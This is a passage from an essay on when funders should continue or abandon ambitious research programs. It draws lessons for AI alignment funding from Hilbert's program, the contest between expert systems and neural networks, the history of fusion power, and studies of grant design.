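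With impossibility results such as Gödel's theorems, one has to ask which aim the result blocks and what it assumes. Turing's work, for example, implies that no general procedure can predict the behavior of every possible program. Engineers can still prove things about one program that they have designed to be easy to check, so Turing's result was never a decisive objection to plans like ARIA's for AI with verifiable guarantees.

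Most alignment programs will never get such a clear verdict, because developers' intentions are not formulas, and the evidence about whether a model follows them is statistical and depends on the model. A failing alignment program is more likely to produce a run of disappointing experiments that its supporters can explain one at a time.

Mathematics could also manage without the result. Glasman observes that set theory kept its central role even though it never passed the test its defenders had set. Nobody has since found a contradiction in the standard axioms, and if somebody does, mathematicians can repair the axioms, as Zermelo did in 1908. Developers may likewise keep building more capable AI without the guarantee a theory was meant to provide, but they may not get the chance to repair a serious failure.

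The largest difference is that Hilbert had no deadline. Counting from 1921, the refutation took nine years, the main results of Gentzen and Turing took fifteen, and reverse mathematics took more than fifty. If a deadline had a 10% chance of arriving each year, as in one row of the earlier table, the refutation would have had a 39% chance of coming in time, the work of Gentzen and Turing 21%, and reverse mathematics about 0.3%. Hilbert's refusal to concede in 1934 did little harm, because Bernays, Gentzen and their successors had decades to sort out what was left. An alignment leader who held out for three years after a refutation might use up most of the time the field had left to try something else.

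## Expert systems and neural networks in competition for support

The longest dispute in AI research was about where a machine's knowledge should come from, and no theorem settled it. One group wrote the knowledge down by hand as rules, while the other built neural networks, which adjust themselves to fit examples. From about 1970 to the late 1980s, most of the money and prestige went to the first group, and work on neural networks shrank to a few small teams. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so funders seem to have backed the wrong program, though it is harder to say whether they could have known that at the time.

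### Knowledge written as rules

An *expert system* gives advice on a narrow subject, using knowledge that its builders collected from human experts. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes MYCIN's two main parts, a knowledge base of rules and an *inference engine* that applies them.

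Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, translates some of the rules into English. Under one rule, if an organism that the laboratory has not yet identified for certain is gram-negative (it fails to hold a standard stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1) that it belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN works backward from a question. To find out whether an organism belongs to a particular family, it searches for rules that would show this, then for rules or test results that would satisfy their conditions, and prompts the doctor for whatever is missing. When two rules support the same conclusion, the second raises the certainty by its own strength times the remaining gap to 1. Evidence of 0.8 and 0.5 therefore combines to 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.

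Shortliffe's version had 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500. The medical knowledge was separate from the engine, so the group could replace it with rules about other subjects, and it built several other systems that way.

DENDRAL, an older Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules, had already shown that specialized knowledge could achieve more than general problem-solving methods. If a few hundred rules produced competence in one area of medicine, perhaps enough rules would produce competence in everything. Pursuing that possibility was a moonshot, whereas building narrow systems was an incremental program that could benefit a hospital or a factory even if the moonshot failed. People used the same words for both, and governments later funded a good deal of the incremental program in the hope of getting the moonshot.

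### Two early successes

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged their prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one set came from a computer. The judges found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. Only four of the nine human prescribers matched MYCIN in never leaving out a drug that the patient turned out to need.

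The best of the Stanford specialists scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the study is much better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The study also tested MYCIN on a proxy for clinical use. The group had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the medical knowledge base in 1978, before the evaluation was published, as *Major Lessons from This Work* recounts. Nobody yet knew whether doctors would accept the advice, what it would cost, or who would be liable for a mistake.

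*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program, later renamed XCON, that the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment used to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into diagrams of how to put the parts together. Digital had tried and failed to write ordinary software for this job. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON came to configure almost every computer that Digital sold and saved the company $25 million a year. The savings estimate depends on a guess about what Digital would otherwise have done, but the company kept using XCON for years, which is good evidence that it was worth having.

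### Why governments paid and then stopped

The Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of science, had lost confidence in AI before either of these successes. It had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI, and he submitted his survey in 1972. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and several replies. Lighthill found respectable results in automation and in computer models of the brain. He thought the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots", had mostly failed.

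Lighthill's main technical objection was the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that has 30 options at each step and must plan ten steps ahead has 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible sequences to consider, and a computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two steps further. Lighthill observed that programs got around this only when programmers supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge about the subject, and he praised DENDRAL for using such knowledge. He therefore endorsed the principle behind expert systems in the report that did the most damage to AI in Britain.

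The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the middle category was basic research into what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behavior, so Lighthill was wrong to judge it by its contribution to the other two. The review was also less independent than it looked. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer and that he spent 39 working days on the review. The council seems to have worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Lighthill still maintained in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish, but most of the British academic establishment stayed skeptical of the field for nearly a decade.

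Funding returned largely because of national rivalry. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason very quickly from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, which again funded knowledge-based systems. DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

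Japan spent more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million, on the project. It built parallel computers with hundreds of processors, but ordinary processors had meanwhile become so fast that few people wanted special machines for logic. An American panel reviewed the results in 1993. Its chairman, Edward Feigenbaum, was one of DENDRAL's creators and had warned ten years earlier that Japan might take the lead. The panel concluded that the project had met most of its hardware goals but had done little to advance AI.

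DARPA had promised a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the office in charge of this work in 1987, regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming and cut AI research sharply. DARPA also wound down the vehicle project. Yet during the 1991 Gulf War, planners used a DARPA-funded program to schedule the movement of troops and supplies, and agency officials later said the program had repaid decades of spending on AI.

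The commercial collapse had a different cause. Most people who built expert systems wrote them in the programming language Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold computers designed to run it, often for $70,000 or more. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987 because general-purpose workstations could now run Lisp nearly as well for much less money. Newspapers and investors saw this as a failure of AI, but customers who switched to workstations could keep using the same expert-system rules.

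### What was wrong with the rules

Politics and the computer market explain much of the timing, but expert systems also had two technical faults that no amount of funding would have fixed. The first was *brittleness*. A system would fail on cases its builders hadn't foreseen, usually without any sign that it couldn't handle them. If a clerk swapped a patient's age and weight, a program might calculate a dose even though no real person could have those values.

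The second was the work of upkeep. A new rule may interfere with any of the old ones, so the possible conflicts grow faster than the rules do. Among 200 rules there are 19,900 pairs, and among 500 there are nearly 125,000. Most pairs don't interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. MYCIN's builders came to think that they had made this harder by writing definitions, causes and chance correlations in one hospital's records as the same type of rule. Digital also had to revise XCON for each new product line.

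A company can tolerate both faults if the subject is narrow and the savings pay for the upkeep. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends the method for problems with a small, closed vocabulary. The faults were much more serious for the larger bet, because the everyday world has no closed vocabulary.

### Cyc, the program that did not stop

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project was a moonshot. He started it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write down the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because readers already have it, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

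*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) argued that a large base of general knowledge would cure brittleness. When a program's specialized knowledge ran out, it could fall back on general knowledge or on an analogy, as a doctor might get ideas by thinking of an infection as an invading army. Lenat and his colleagues also expected the knowledge base to become easier to extend as it grew, because a new entry could often be an edited copy of an old one. They thought that a large enough system, like a person, would learn more easily the more it already knew.

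In 1983, Lenat and several of the most prominent people in AI estimated that the job would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. In a later paper, also called *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms. He admitted that the project had started with little chance of success, and he expected machine learning to help from about that time on. By 2021 Cycorp, the company that had taken over the project, was advertising tens of millions of rules (*Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform*, 2021). Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

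The estimate of the work was therefore about right, but the work still did not produce general competence. A funder who watched only for cost overruns would not have noticed this failure.

The speed of the work was more informative. The first million axioms took 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. If the other 29 million took 1,900 person-years, the later rate was about 15,000. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but if existing knowledge had made new knowledge much easier to add, the rate should have risen many times over, and it rose by only about half. Cyc's plan also contained a natural kill criterion, because the system was supposed to begin learning for itself, largely by reading, after about a decade, but Lenat set a later date when that one passed.

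Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it spotted a possible case of insider trading. Cyc could infer that two people knew each other because an organizational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. The CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic also sought Cyc's help, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. Sales can keep a company going, but these are weak evidence for the bet Lenat made in 1984, because Cyc never competed on public benchmarks and ordinary expert systems and databases could have handled its known commercial uses.

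Lenat died in 2023, and the assessments since then disagree mostly in tone. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it himself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols, credits Lenat in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* as the first to try really hard to make the symbolic approach work. Liu concludes that Cyc failed, that the company's secrecy made matters worse, and that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in it. Near the end of his life, Lenat proposed adding a system like Cyc to language models to make them more trustworthy, which may yet prove useful but is a much smaller claim than his original one.

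### Neural networks after 1969

The simplest neural network, the *perceptron*, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks can't do certain simple tasks.

The usual small example is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so t can't be negative. With one input on, the output must be 1, so a and b must each be greater than t. With both on, the total a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the network outputs 1 when it should output 0.

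Minsky and Papert knew that an extra layer between the inputs and the output removes this limit, but nobody had a good way to train that layer. They suspected that larger networks would also be a dead end, but they presented this as an intuition and called testing it an important research problem. Many readers still took the book as a proof against the whole approach. The book contributed to the decline, but so did slow computers and a shift in funding toward symbolic AI that had already begun.

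The neural network program survived on support from small patrons, many of them outside AI. Psychologists and brain scientists wanted network models for their own purposes, and Lighthill accepted speculative theorists of this kind within the part of the field he approved of. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who replied to Lighthill's report, was supervising Geoffrey Hinton's doctorate at Edinburgh and kept urging him to give up on neural networks.

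In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called *backpropagation* could train the extra layers. It works backward from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly. Paul Werbos had described the idea in a 1974 thesis that few people noticed. By 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had a network that read handwritten zip codes, though Lighthill had thought handwriting was completely out of reach. After rejecting the 9% of digits it classified with the least confidence, the network misread about 1% of the rest.

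Interest in neural networks fell again in the late 1990s, when other learning methods did as well or better with the data and computers available. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, supported a small program under Hinton from 2004. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered an image-recognition contest with a network trained on 1.2 million pictures. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

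It is fair to call this premature abandonment, but its effects are easy to exaggerate. Training the 2012 network took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, would have needed about a century at its peak speed, and a top machine of 1990 about six years. No amount of funding in 1975 could have produced the 2012 result. More likely, the field lost the twelve years between Werbos's thesis and the 1986 paper, when so few people were working on networks that hardly anyone could recognize that he had solved the field's main problem.

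### What a funder could have seen in 1975 and 1990

A funder comparing the two programs in 1975 had good reasons to give most of the money to rule-based expert systems. Expert systems kept producing new successes, which made the program progressive in Lakatos's sense. Meanwhile, a theorem had established limits on what simple neural networks could compute, and researchers had no method for training larger ones.

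The mistake was letting neural networks' share of support fall almost to nothing, and the evidence against doing so was already in print. The theorem covered only the simplest networks, and Minsky and Papert had named the question that was still open. Two or three mathematically able people with modest equipment could have worked on it, so continuing the research would have cost very little. We remember this case because it worked, and nobody has counted the other neglected ideas, so it doesn't show that every such idea with an open question deserves a grant.

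By 1990 the evidence had changed, and the most useful sign was probably the cost of the next improvement. Each rule added to an expert system took an expert's time, which was not getting cheaper, and increased the upkeep. Neural networks could learn from examples instead, as Bell Labs had shown by training one to recognize digits without writing rules for their shapes. They improved with more examples and more computing, and the price of computing was falling every year.

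That should have made a funder doubt that hand-written rules would produce general competence. It was much weaker evidence that networks would succeed, because nobody knew how far they would improve, and for another fifteen years many competent researchers got better results from other methods. A good decision in 1990 would have been to stop paying for the rule-based moonshot, leave the narrow systems to the companies that profited from them, and give networks a substantial share of the funding, but not all of it. The billion-dollar budget and the collapse of Symbolics were the most visible signs but the least useful, because the budget reflected fear of Japan and the collapse reflected the price of workstations.

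Alignment funders could ask for the same figures now. A team that is explaining a neural network piece by piece, and expects to speed up as its knowledge accumulates, can report each year how many hours of expert time each piece takes. If that number has not fallen much after three years, the promised speedup deserves as little credit as Cyc's did.

A falling figure would be encouraging, though the team may just have reached some easy pieces. The funder would also need to estimate when the cost will be low enough to matter. Neural networks took 26 years to get from a working training method to the result that persuaded the field. If the deadline had a 10% chance of arriving each year, a program that slow would have only about a 6% chance of finishing in time.

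## Fusion power: missed dates, closed machines and continued progress

Governments have paid for fusion research since the early 1950s, but no fusion plant has yet sold electricity. Unlike Hilbert's program, which Gödel's theorem refuted, the fusion program was never proved unworkable, and its results kept improving by the measures its researchers cared about most. Funders therefore had no obvious point at which to stop, even though they had no reliable date for working fusion power.

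### How physicists measure progress

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Most designs heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas of charged particles. Some researchers hold the plasma in place with magnets, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a *tokamak*. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it flies apart.

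The *fusion gain*, Q, is the fusion power a plasma produces divided by the power used to heat it. At Q = 1 the plasma breaks even, but a power plant would still use far more electricity than it made. Suppose a plant heats its plasma with 50 megawatts, turns heat into electricity at 40% efficiency, and runs heaters that are also 40% efficient. The heaters need 125 megawatts of electricity. At Q = 1 the plant has 100 megawatts of heat, half from fusion and half from the heaters, and can make only 40 megawatts of electricity from it. At Q = 10 it has 550 megawatts of heat and makes 220 megawatts of electricity, which leaves 95 megawatts to run the magnets and pumps and to sell.

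To raise Q, physicists try to raise the *triple product*:

density × temperature × confinement time

The confinement time measures how well the plasma keeps its heat. In the useful range of temperatures, fusion power is roughly proportional to the square of the product of density and temperature. The rate of heat loss is proportional to that same product divided by the confinement time. The ratio of fusion power to heat loss is therefore roughly proportional to density times temperature times confinement time, which is the triple product.

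Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compiled these figures for a broad range of experiments and warned that the figures are only one of many equally important factors in whether a design could become a commercial plant. In 1976, American planners listed 21 things that a demonstration reactor would need. Only four concerned physics, and the other 17 included materials, tritium processing, maintenance and cost.

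The physics advanced enormously. The fusion power that tokamaks produced rose nearly a trillionfold in about 30 years, according to Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000), and the best machines reached a Q of about 0.6. But these machines were built to run for only a few seconds, and most of the other 17 items had received much less attention than the physics.

### The 1976 plan

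*Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, published by the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration in 1976, set out five funding paths, called Logics. Under Logic I, the government would pay for research at an arbitrary level and might never get a power plant. Logic II would produce a demonstration reactor in about 2005, Logic III in 1998, Logic IV in the early to middle 1990s and Logic V around 1990. The planners treated Logic III as the reference case. They estimated a total cost of roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars and expected a reactor between 1993 and 2005.

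The slower Logic II would have cost $16.2 billion, more than the $15.5 billion for Logic III, because a slower program has staff and running costs for more years. Speed added heavily to the cost only in Logic V, which came to $20.1 billion.

In 1980, Congress passed a law that set 2000 as the target year for a demonstration reactor, but it never appropriated the money needed to meet that target. The table compares two of the plan's paths with what Congress provided, in millions of 1978 dollars. The last column shows the appropriations that Rowberg lists, converted to 1978 dollars.

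| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1981 | 386 | 648 | 298 |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 273 |
| 1988 | 572 | 879 | 190 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |

From 1978 to 1998, the program received about $4.5 billion, or 29% of the cost of Logic III.

### How much of the delay money explains

Fusion researchers often say that their forecast for 1998 depended on funding they never received. They are right, so the missed date wasn't a broken promise, but this doesn't show that the funding would have been enough. Stephen Dean, who chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, argues in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that a tokamak proposed for the early 1990s would probably have reached *ignition* if Congress had paid for it. Ignition is the point at which fusion heats the fuel enough to keep the reaction going.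 He may be right about that machine, but most of the engineering would still have remained to be done after ignition.

Comparing results per dollar instead of per year suggests that the planners were optimistic about the work as well as the budget. Logic III would have spent its first $4.5 billion by about 1985, when the planners expected to finish a reactor for testing ignition or prototype power equipment. For the same money, the United States got the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton and several smaller machines, but no ignition reactor, and none of its tokamaks broke even. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a slow program spends more of its money on salaries.

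Laser fusion provides a better test because it did get its funding. The US nuclear weapons program paid for it and built the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Dean reported in 2004 that NIF was aiming for ignition around 2010, but it did not achieve ignition until December 2022. The physics was harder than first expected. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalled that John Nuckolls, who proposed the approach some sixty years ago, predicted ignition would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it took about two million.

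The planners of 1976 also knew much less about tokamaks than their schedule implied. Physicists discovered only in 1982 that a plasma can switch into a state that holds heat much better, and a Swiss team found a reliable way to predict how much heating the switch requires only this year, as Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*. The 1982 discovery was a welcome surprise, but a schedule also has to allow for bad ones. Under Logic III, even the path labeled "pessimistic" ended with a working tokamak reactor in 2005, just seven years late.

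Fusion's funding and technical problems can't be fully separated, because missed dates led to smaller budgets, which pushed the dates back further. By the mid-1980s the energy crisis was over and Congress wanted to cut spending, but it had also heard in 1984 that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away. Rowberg thinks the realization that fusion would take several decades was a turning point in how Congress treated the program.

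The shortage of money is enough to explain why no reactor existed in 1998. Full funding would probably have produced bigger machines and faster answers, but the reactor would still have been late.

### A machine that nobody turned on

A *magnetic mirror* holds plasma in a straight tube, with stronger magnetic fields at the ends to reflect escaping particles. In 1977, Livermore received $11 million to test an improved version in a small experiment. Construction of a much larger machine, the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, began the same year, before the small experiment had produced results. When the small experiment did well, Livermore redesigned the large machine around the improved version, and the large machine's final cost was $372 million, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*.

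About 300 people attended the dedication of the Mirror Fusion Test Facility on February 21, 1986. The government shut it down the same day, before anyone had run it. In a letter to the program's director, the energy secretary, John Herrington, blamed the deficit for the closure and conceded that this was "perhaps not the best use of our national talent and resources." Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* quotes the letter and Edwin Kintner, the official who had backed the machine. Kintner said that everybody was concentrating on tokamaks and he wanted the tokamak researchers to have to "look over their shoulders."

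Under the forward-looking rule, only the cost of running the facility and the value of its results mattered, not the eight years and $350 million already invested, which a California congressman cited in its defense. Rowberg quotes 1999 estimates that operating a facility in this price range costs at least $50 million a year. Adjusted for inflation, that would have been about a tenth of the 1987 fusion budget, which seems a low price for finding out whether the mirror worked at large scale.

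It was a low price only if a good result could have changed what the government did next. By 1986 the tokamak was well ahead, the budget was falling, and the next mirror machine would have cost far more. If the Department of Energy had already decided never to pay for that machine, a successful experiment would have been interesting but of little use to the energy program, and closing the facility was defensible. But in that case the department should have stopped building the facility years earlier. The 1976 plan scheduled a formal assessment of mirrors for 1982, when much of the construction money could still have been saved.

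These assessments were close to kill criteria. The planners set dates for rating each approach's physics and engineering "good," "fair" or "poor." But for tokamaks, a "poor" rating led only to another assessment three years later, so no result on the schedule would have ended the work.

### Leaving ITER and coming back

ITER, a very large tokamak, grew out of the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Europe and Japan designed it together because each doubted it could afford such a machine alone. In 1995 Congress gave the American fusion program a third less than the Department of Energy had requested and told it to concentrate on science. The department canceled its next tokamak, closed TFTR in 1997, and left ITER in 1998 on instructions from Congress.

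Congress said it was leaving because it doubted that the tokamak was the most promising technology and that the other partners would keep their commitments. Both doubts were reasonable at the time. The partners had just put off the decision to build, partly because new American work on tokamak theory had raised questions about how well the design would perform.

The remaining partners redesigned ITER to cost about half as much, and the United States rejoined in 2003. The partners did not sign the agreement to build it in southern France until 2006, so the American absence probably caused little delay, and it saved some money. Closing the country's largest tokamak, TFTR, and canceling its successor did more damage to the domestic program. A member can rejoin an international project within a few years if the others keep it going, but nobody was keeping TFTR going for the United States to return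 to.

ITER's delays are further evidence that Congress is not solely to blame for fusion's missed dates. In 2024, ITER's managers announced that research operations would begin in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039, four years later than previously planned for those experiments. The project has had many billions of dollars, and its delays have come largely from faulty parts, the pandemic and the difficulty of assembling components from many countries.

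### Alcator C-Mod and the new magnets

ITER also contributed to the third closure, that of Alcator C-Mod, a small tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with unusually strong magnets. In 2012, as ITER's bills rose, the Department of Energy proposed to close C-Mod and rely on two other American machines. Congress kept it open for a few more years, and it ran for the last time on September 30, 2016. That day, its researchers set a record for plasma pressure that still stands, according to *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Shankland, 2026).

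Fusion power per unit of volume rises with the square of the pressure. Doubling the pressure therefore lets designers get the same power from a quarter of the volume, and a smaller machine is much cheaper. The pressure a tokamak can hold rises with roughly the square of the magnetic field, so power per unit of volume rises with about the fourth power of the field.

Physicists had known this for decades, but they couldn't use it in a power plant. C-Mod's magnets were copper, which wastes so much electricity as heat that the machine could run only in short pulses. The superconductors available to ITER's designers waste almost no electricity but stop working in very strong fields. A reasonable official in 2012 could therefore have seen C-Mod as a good physics experiment that would not lead to a power plant.

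This changed mostly because of work outside fusion. In 1986, the year the mirror facility closed, two physicists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich discovered ceramics that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. Some of them also stay superconducting in much stronger magnetic fields. The ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire, and companies spent more than two decades learning to produce them as long, flexible tape for power cables and other electrical equipment. When good tape became available in the 2010s, the MIT group designed a compact tokamak around it.

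C-Mod veterans founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) in 2018. Their first machine, SPARC, has a top magnetic field of 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 for ITER. If the plasma in each machine reached the highest pressure its field allows, SPARC would produce about 28 times as much power per cubic meter of plasma as ITER.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) began with the part most likely to fail. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), its chief science officer recalls that outside physicists' main doubt about the SPARC reactor was whether anyone could build the magnets. CFS tested a large prototype magnet in 2021, and investors then put in $1.8 billion. If the test had failed, investors would have found out before paying for most of the reactor.

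CFS came out of the closure of C-Mod, but that does not show that the closure was a good decision. CFS designed SPARC drawing on more than twenty years of C-Mod results, and the idea was already circulating before the closure. Still, the closure did much less harm than it might have, because the people were still together and could take their knowledge to a new project. The mirror facility's parts were mostly scavenged or scrapped by 1998. Mirrors have since returned on a small scale. In 2024, a machine at the University of Wisconsin produced its first plasma using superconducting magnets that CFS had built.

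### Fusion in late 2026

NIF remains the only machine to have passed Q = 1. Its first ignition, in 2022, produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from about two megajoules of laser light. Its record, from April 2025, is 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). In February 2026, NIF's director reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) that damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy.

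These gains leave out the electricity that the lasers use, which was about 422 megajoules in the 2022 experiment. The fusion energy released was less than 1% of that, and even the record would be only about 2%. NIF's designers built it to study nuclear weapons and ignition, not to be efficient, and newer lasers waste less. Still, NIF's "net energy gain" is at least fifty times too small for a power plant.

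In August, the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) said its SPARC tokamak was about 80% complete, as Trabish (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*. CFS designed SPARC to reach a Q of more than 10 and aims to pass 1 in 2027, two years later than it first planned, which is a short delay for fusion. A result anywhere near 10 would be strong evidence that compact tokamaks work. If SPARC can't reach 1, CFS will find it hard to explain the failure away.

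The skeptics mostly accept that SPARC could work, but they have doubts about what comes afterwards. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) collects several of these doubts. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, expects the experiments of the next decade to produce substantial power only in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds, too short to sell as electricity. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at UCLA, points out that a failure inside the chamber could shut a plant for months. A plant would also have to make its own tritium, which researchers have done only in the laboratory. All three problems fall under the 17 non-physics items on the 1976 list.

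Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. He expects about ten years of testing after that, and a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. Some companies promise power much sooner, including Helion, which plans to supply Microsoft in 2028, but a company that needs money has good reason to name an early date. Investors put $3.8 billion into fusion startups in the first eight months of 2026, which shows that many people think fusion is worth the risk.

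### Asking how many years remain

In 1976, the reference plan put a demonstration reactor 22 years away. In 1990, a government committee recommended 2025 as the target, then 35 years away. The commercial reactor Cowley forecasts is now about 24 years away. These forecasts describe somewhat different plants, so they can't be compared exactly, but the expected wait is about as long as it was in 1976, despite half a century of real progress.

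A field with a deadline should therefore ask how many years remain, as well as for evidence of progress. Suppose the team of five says at the start that its theory will take eight years. After two years it can explain ten times as many features of small networks, but it now thinks the theory is seven years away. If the estimate keeps falling by one year every two years, the theory will take another fourteen, and the funder should judge it as a fourteen-year program despite the tenfold gain.

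This only works if the team estimates the whole job, including the parts it hasn't started. The planners of 1976 had a good method for this, which they called roll-back planning. They began with the finished reactor and worked backward to every test it would have to pass. An alignment team could start with a developer who relies on its theory to decide whether to release a model. The theory would have to work on the largest networks, give an answer within days, and be convincing to people who didn't help develop it. If all the progress so far is on small networks, the team still hasn't started on most of these requirements.

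The Department of Energy gave up its target date in the mid-1990s and told Congress that the pace would depend on scientific advances. This was a sensible way to run a science program, and more honest than inventing another date. An alignment program can also work without a target date, but its funder should then support it for its by-products and in case the deadline is far off, and shouldn't count on it if the deadline is near.

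The new magnets show why a stalled program shouldn't be written off, since the technology it needs may come from people working on something else. But that possibility is a poor reason to keep funding the program in full. The magnet test in 2021 came 35 years after the discovery in Zurich, and nobody in 1986 could have known which stalled program would benefit. A team that shelves an alignment approach can list the outside developments that would revive it, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of some calculation, and have someone check the list every year.

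## Statistical studies and experiments on funding risky research

Hilbert's program, expert systems and fusion are all famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often ambitious programs succeed. Suppose funders dropped 200 unpopular programs in the 1970s, and four of them, including neural networks, would have worked. If historians write about all four but only two of the other 196, a reader will conclude that two thirds of abandoned programs were worth keeping, when the true figure is 2%.

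Fame can also make ambitious research look worse than it is. Fusion is well known partly because it is expensive and late, while a cheap program that met its goals on time gets less attention. Finding a success rate requires starting with a list of everyone who received a certain kind of support, including those who achieved nothing with it.

### Long grants and patient funders

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, appoints investigators for five years and usually renews them at least once. It lets them change direction and is fairly lenient at the first review. If it doesn't renew someone, it phases out their funding over two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, mostly pays for a specific project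 for three to five years, and a scientist with poor results may lose the grant at the next review.

"Incentives and Creativity" (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but had no HHMI appointment. Azoulay and his coauthors weighted the second group to resemble the first and looked at how the scientists' publications changed after the appointments. The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had about 35% more flops, defined as papers that did worse than the author's least-cited earlier work.

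The HHMI scientists published more papers of every kind, including the flops that people often cite as the downside of the extra hits. If a comparison scientist writes 100 papers, including two hits and 20 flops, an HHMI scientist would write 139, including about four hits and 27 flops. The share of papers that are hits rises from 2% to 2.8%, while the share that are flops stays at about a fifth.

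The HHMI study can't separate the effect of patient funding from the investigators' other advantages. HHMI chose them carefully, and its committees may have noticed promise that doesn't show in a publication record. It also gave them more money and a famous name, which may attract better students and more citations. The study is therefore good evidence for the whole HHMI package, but weaker evidence for long grants alone.

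Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of grant length in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). They asked professors how hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, and the effects were small. Longer grants also made them care less about speed, which is a drawback if there is a deadline. These are survey answers, and professors may behave differently with real money.

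### Paying people to explore

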